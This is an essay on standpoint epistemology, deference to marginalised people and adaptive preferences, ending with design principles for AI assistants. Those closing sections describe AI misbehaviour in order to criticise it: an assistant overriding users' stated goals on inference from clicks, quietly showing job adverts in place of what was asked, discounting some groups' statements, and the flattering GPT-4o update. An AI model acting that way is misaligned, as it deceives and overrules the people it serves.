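Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, think that a habit of deference makes people lazy. They start from standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position affects what they can know and that marginalised people have some advantages in understanding oppression. They argue that a standpoint is an achievement that everyone has to work for. Marginalised people are better placed to reach it because they are there when the discrimination happens, but outsiders can reach it too. Tilton and Toole therefore reject the conclusion, which many readers have drawn, that outsiders can never understand oppression and must simply accept what they hear.

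The café owner deferred to the customer and took down the sign without knowing what was wrong with it. As a result, the owner can't explain the decision to an employee and may not recognise the same insult on a menu, so the customer has to keep telling the owner what is insulting. Tilton and Toole would have the owner give the customer's statement special weight and then try to find out why it is true.

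In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. Pearlman and Williams accept that the owner may read more about the subject afterwards, and they warn against demanding explanations from people who may be tired of giving them. But they also say that someone who defers treats the matter as settled and doesn't look for evidence to test it. That would be a mistake in the trader's case, where the aid worker can act on her word at once and still investigate. If he simply believed her about the neighbours, he would leave her alone but have no reason to phone them, and the agency might keep running a course that doesn't help.

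In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò objects that deference usually benefits the wrong people. A journalist named Helen once offered him a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor whose parents entered the United States as skilled workers, and he had never lived in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. If he had, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together. The group members whom powerful outsiders meet usually got there through advantages that most of the group lacks, so deferring to them can give the group's elite control of its agenda.

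He prefers to build institutions that answer to people who aren't in the room when decisions are made. In April 2014, the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River, and within a month residents complained that the tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental department insisted it was safe and produced a doctored report on lead that left out two contaminated samples. Residents then worked with scientists who had laboratories, handed out test kits to their neighbours, and proved that the report was fraudulent. The emergency manager who had overseen the switch was African American, as were many of the residents.

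Táíwò uses Flint as an argument against deference, but the case also shows what deference could have done. If officials had acted on the first complaints, they could have tested the water honestly or changed the supply before children drank it for many more months. But residents couldn't see or smell how much lead was in the water, and believing them wouldn't by itself have replaced any pipes. They needed officials to act on their complaints and laboratories to measure the lead.

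### When members of the group disagree

Pearlman and Williams say that when equally trustworthy members of a group contradict each other, the hearer has no duty to defer to any one of them. He should suspend belief or investigate further, and he must not simply pick the one who agrees with him. Many Americans made that mistake when they listened to the Afghan women's association RAWA only on the subject of the Taliban.

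Some people seem to disagree when they only want different things for themselves. If one trader wants the tailoring course and another doesn't, each is telling the truth about herself, and the agency can offer the course to both. Similarly, if one woman in a Maharashtra brothel wants to leave and another wants to stay, police can help the first without detaining the second. Outsiders can avoid creating a conflict by asking each person what she wants, rather than asking what "the community" wants.

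Other decisions, such as those about a village's only well or a country's brothel law, have to be the same for everyone. An outsider then needs to know who hasn't spoken, as many women hadn't at the public meetings in the Bhil villages. Private interviews with a random sample of households would have given a fairer picture, but they wouldn't have shown how to weigh a few people's urgent need against most people's mild preference.

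Pearlman and Williams suggest using agreement as a check on internalised oppression, in which people accept a demeaning view of their own group. If a gay man says that gay people should live as heterosexuals, for example, they think hearers may suspend belief because his statement conflicts with what most gay people say. Agreement across a group, by contrast, suggests that oppression hasn't badly distorted its members' views. This check fails in the cases that most interest theorists of adaptive preferences, because if the same conditions affect a whole group in the same way, its members will agree whether or not they are right. The malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, for instance, apparently agreed that nothing was wrong with their health.

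### A suspicion that starts a conversation

Khader's 2011 book proposes a way to take such cases seriously without overriding anyone. She calls it a deliberative approach. An outsider who suspects an adaptive preference has a reason to talk to the person, and hasn't yet established anything about her. Enoch's example of the woman who goes hungry for her family shows how the approach would work:

1. A health worker notices that the woman is malnourished and that she serves herself last. This conflicts with basic flourishing, so the health worker has grounds for suspicion.
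2. The health worker looks for another explanation, such as a trade-off. The woman may eat less because her husband beats her when his plate isn't full.
3. The health worker asks her what she gains from eating last, what would happen if she didn't, and whether she would want the same for her daughter. She can reject the suspicion, and she can dispute the health worker's idea of a good life.
4. If she agrees that something is wrong, the two of them work out what to change. That might be the food supply, her safety or her husband's behaviour, and possibly her own view of what she deserves.

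The woman takes part in the diagnosis as well as the remedy, so the health worker can't consult her only about the treatment. Khader also holds that the suspicion doesn't justify coercion. If the woman hears everything the health worker has to say and still eats last, the health worker can leave the offer of food open and come back later.

The approach depends on the woman being free to disagree, so whoever talks to her should have no say over any aid she needs. The conversation is also slow, so a health worker with sixty patients a day will have to save it for choices that do serious harm.

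Even a conversation can harm a person if it tries to change the values on which she has built her life. If an outsider talked Amal, the woman in Cairo who trained herself to be shy, out of her piety, she would lose more than a preference, because her friends, her daily practice and her idea of a good person all depend on it. She might be grateful afterwards, but she would be judging by her new values, and a missionary could cite a convert's gratitude in the same way. By contrast, telling a trader that a course has evening classes does not challenge her values.

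This is a reason to begin with food, money and information and let the person herself raise her deep values, but not a reason to treat those values as beyond question. Vasanti's belief that abuse was part of a woman's lot may have been as deep as Amal's piety, and she was better off without it. But she seems to have given it up after she had left her husband and could earn a living, among other women who had done the same, and no outsider needed to challenge it.

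### Rules for an AI assistant

An AI assistant can't resolve to look again as Murdoch's mother-in-law did, so its developers have to turn humility into rules. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's choices, including ones Claude wouldn't make. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec covers disagreement more directly. If the model thinks a conversation may not serve the user's longer-term goals, it should say so briefly and respectfully, then respect the user's decision once they have understood the concern.

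Under either set of rules, a chatbot could tell the trader she was wrong to want help with her stall, but it would still give her that help. These rules cover only conversation, though. The assistant on her phone also ranks job adverts by her clicks, and whoever builds the ranking decides how much her words count, so the builders would need further requirements.

#### Staying uncertain

The assistant should never be certain of what she wants. If it assigns zero probability to her wanting help with the stall, nothing she says can raise it, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Its builders should also leave some probability for aims they haven't thought of, such as minding grandchildren. However, an uncertain assistant is slower and vaguer, and a user who has given a clear instruction may find its doubts tiresome.

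#### Asking first

A system designed to distrust users' answers has no reason to ask what they want, though asking seems the obvious way to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose 100 traders have all clicked on many job adverts, but 80 want jobs and 20 want help with their stalls. An assistant that relies on the clicks sends job adverts to all of them and is wrong about 20. If it asks them and follows their answers, and they name their real goal 88 per cent of the time, it is wrong about only 12.

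If β for the trader's statements is 0.5, the assistant sends job adverts whatever she says. It calculates that asking her the question would waste her time, so it never asks, and never collects the answers that might show it was wrong to distrust her. Its builders therefore have to require it to ask when the stakes are high enough, and to let her answer decide the matter when it concerns only her own life.

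Questions also burden the people who answer them. In this example, asking 100 people prevents eight mistakes, which is about 12 questions for each mistake avoided. That is too many for an advert that someone can scroll past, but very few for a loan application. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly asks the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of interrupting the user.

#### Saying so

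When the assistant's inference contradicts what the trader says, it should tell her, because she can't correct a judgement she doesn't know about. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to be open about declining part of a task, and not to hand over a weaker result while pretending to do its best. An assistant would break the spirit of that rule if the trader asked about her stall and it quietly filled her screen with job adverts.

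Openness about what an assistant has inferred can be dangerous, however. The message "You seem to be looking for a shelter" is useful to a woman who is alone with her phone, but it could get her beaten if her husband reads it. On a shared phone, the assistant should wait for her to open a private page before it shows her the inference.

#### Correction and appeal

The trader should be able to change what the assistant believes about her and appeal to a person who can overrule it. Fricker's argument about freedom applies even if the assistant nearly always does what she asks, because she still depends on the agency's goodwill if it could change a setting and leave her with no recourse.

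Appeals cost money, and some people will abuse them. Someone collecting opioids from several doctors can also say the prescriptions were for a pet, so the reviewer has to check with the vet. Appeals also favour people who write well and have free time, which is the problem Táíwò raises. An agency could reduce this bias by accepting appeals by voice message and by reviewing some overrides that nobody has complained about.

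#### Checking whose statements count for less

Even if builders give the model rules, they have to audit the system by counting what it does, because a model can state that it will treat people alike and still discount what some of them say, as Luna did in the urn game. Suppose the assistant overrides 15 per cent of stallholders' requests and 5 per cent of shopkeepers'. The gap may be unfair, or stallholders may more often ask for things they later regret.

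To find out, the agency could carry out a random tenth of the harmless requests that the assistant would have overridden, then ask the users a month later whether they were glad. Suppose 80 per cent of each group say yes. The assistant's overrides are then wrong equally often for both groups, but stallholders experience three times as many mistaken ones, 12 in every 100 requests compared with four. In that case the agency should trust everyone more, and stallholders would gain the most. However, some users will get something they regret, and the agency has to record who belongs to which group, information that a lender or the police might want.

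#### Flattery and danger

An assistant that follows all these rules could still fail people by agreeing with them too readily. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had become too flattering. Both companies' rules now forbid flattery, and the distinction between the four kinds of claim shows that respecting a person's account doesn't require it. Praising the trader's plan to borrow at 10 per cent a month would treat her as unable to bear the facts. The assistant can accept that she wants to keep her stall, and why, and still tell her that the plan will ruin her.

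Deference can also leave people in danger. A user who says "I'm fine" may be suicidal, or may have a violent partner in the room. Both companies make an exception for such cases. Anthropic has Claude give basic safety information or point to emergency services whenever someone's life is at risk, even if the business that runs the app has told it to stick to other subjects. OpenAI asks its models to carefully raise the possibility of imminent harm and offer help, but generally to accept the user's answers and not investigate outside the conversation.

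This resembles Pearlman and Williams's advice about the friend, in reverse. The model may doubt that the user is fine, but it acts on that doubt only by making an offer the user can refuse. Some people will refuse it and come to harm. The rule also doesn't cover harm to others, since a parent has no special authority on whether a child is fine.

A stronger response would save some of those who refuse, but also reach many people who were telling the truth. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million are in serious danger, and that a system detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 900 people who are in danger and nearly 10,000 who aren't. If the assistant shows each of them a phone number, most will lose only a few seconds. If it calls the police, officers will go to eleven homes where nobody was in danger for every one where somebody was, and some of those visits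 will endanger people who were safe.
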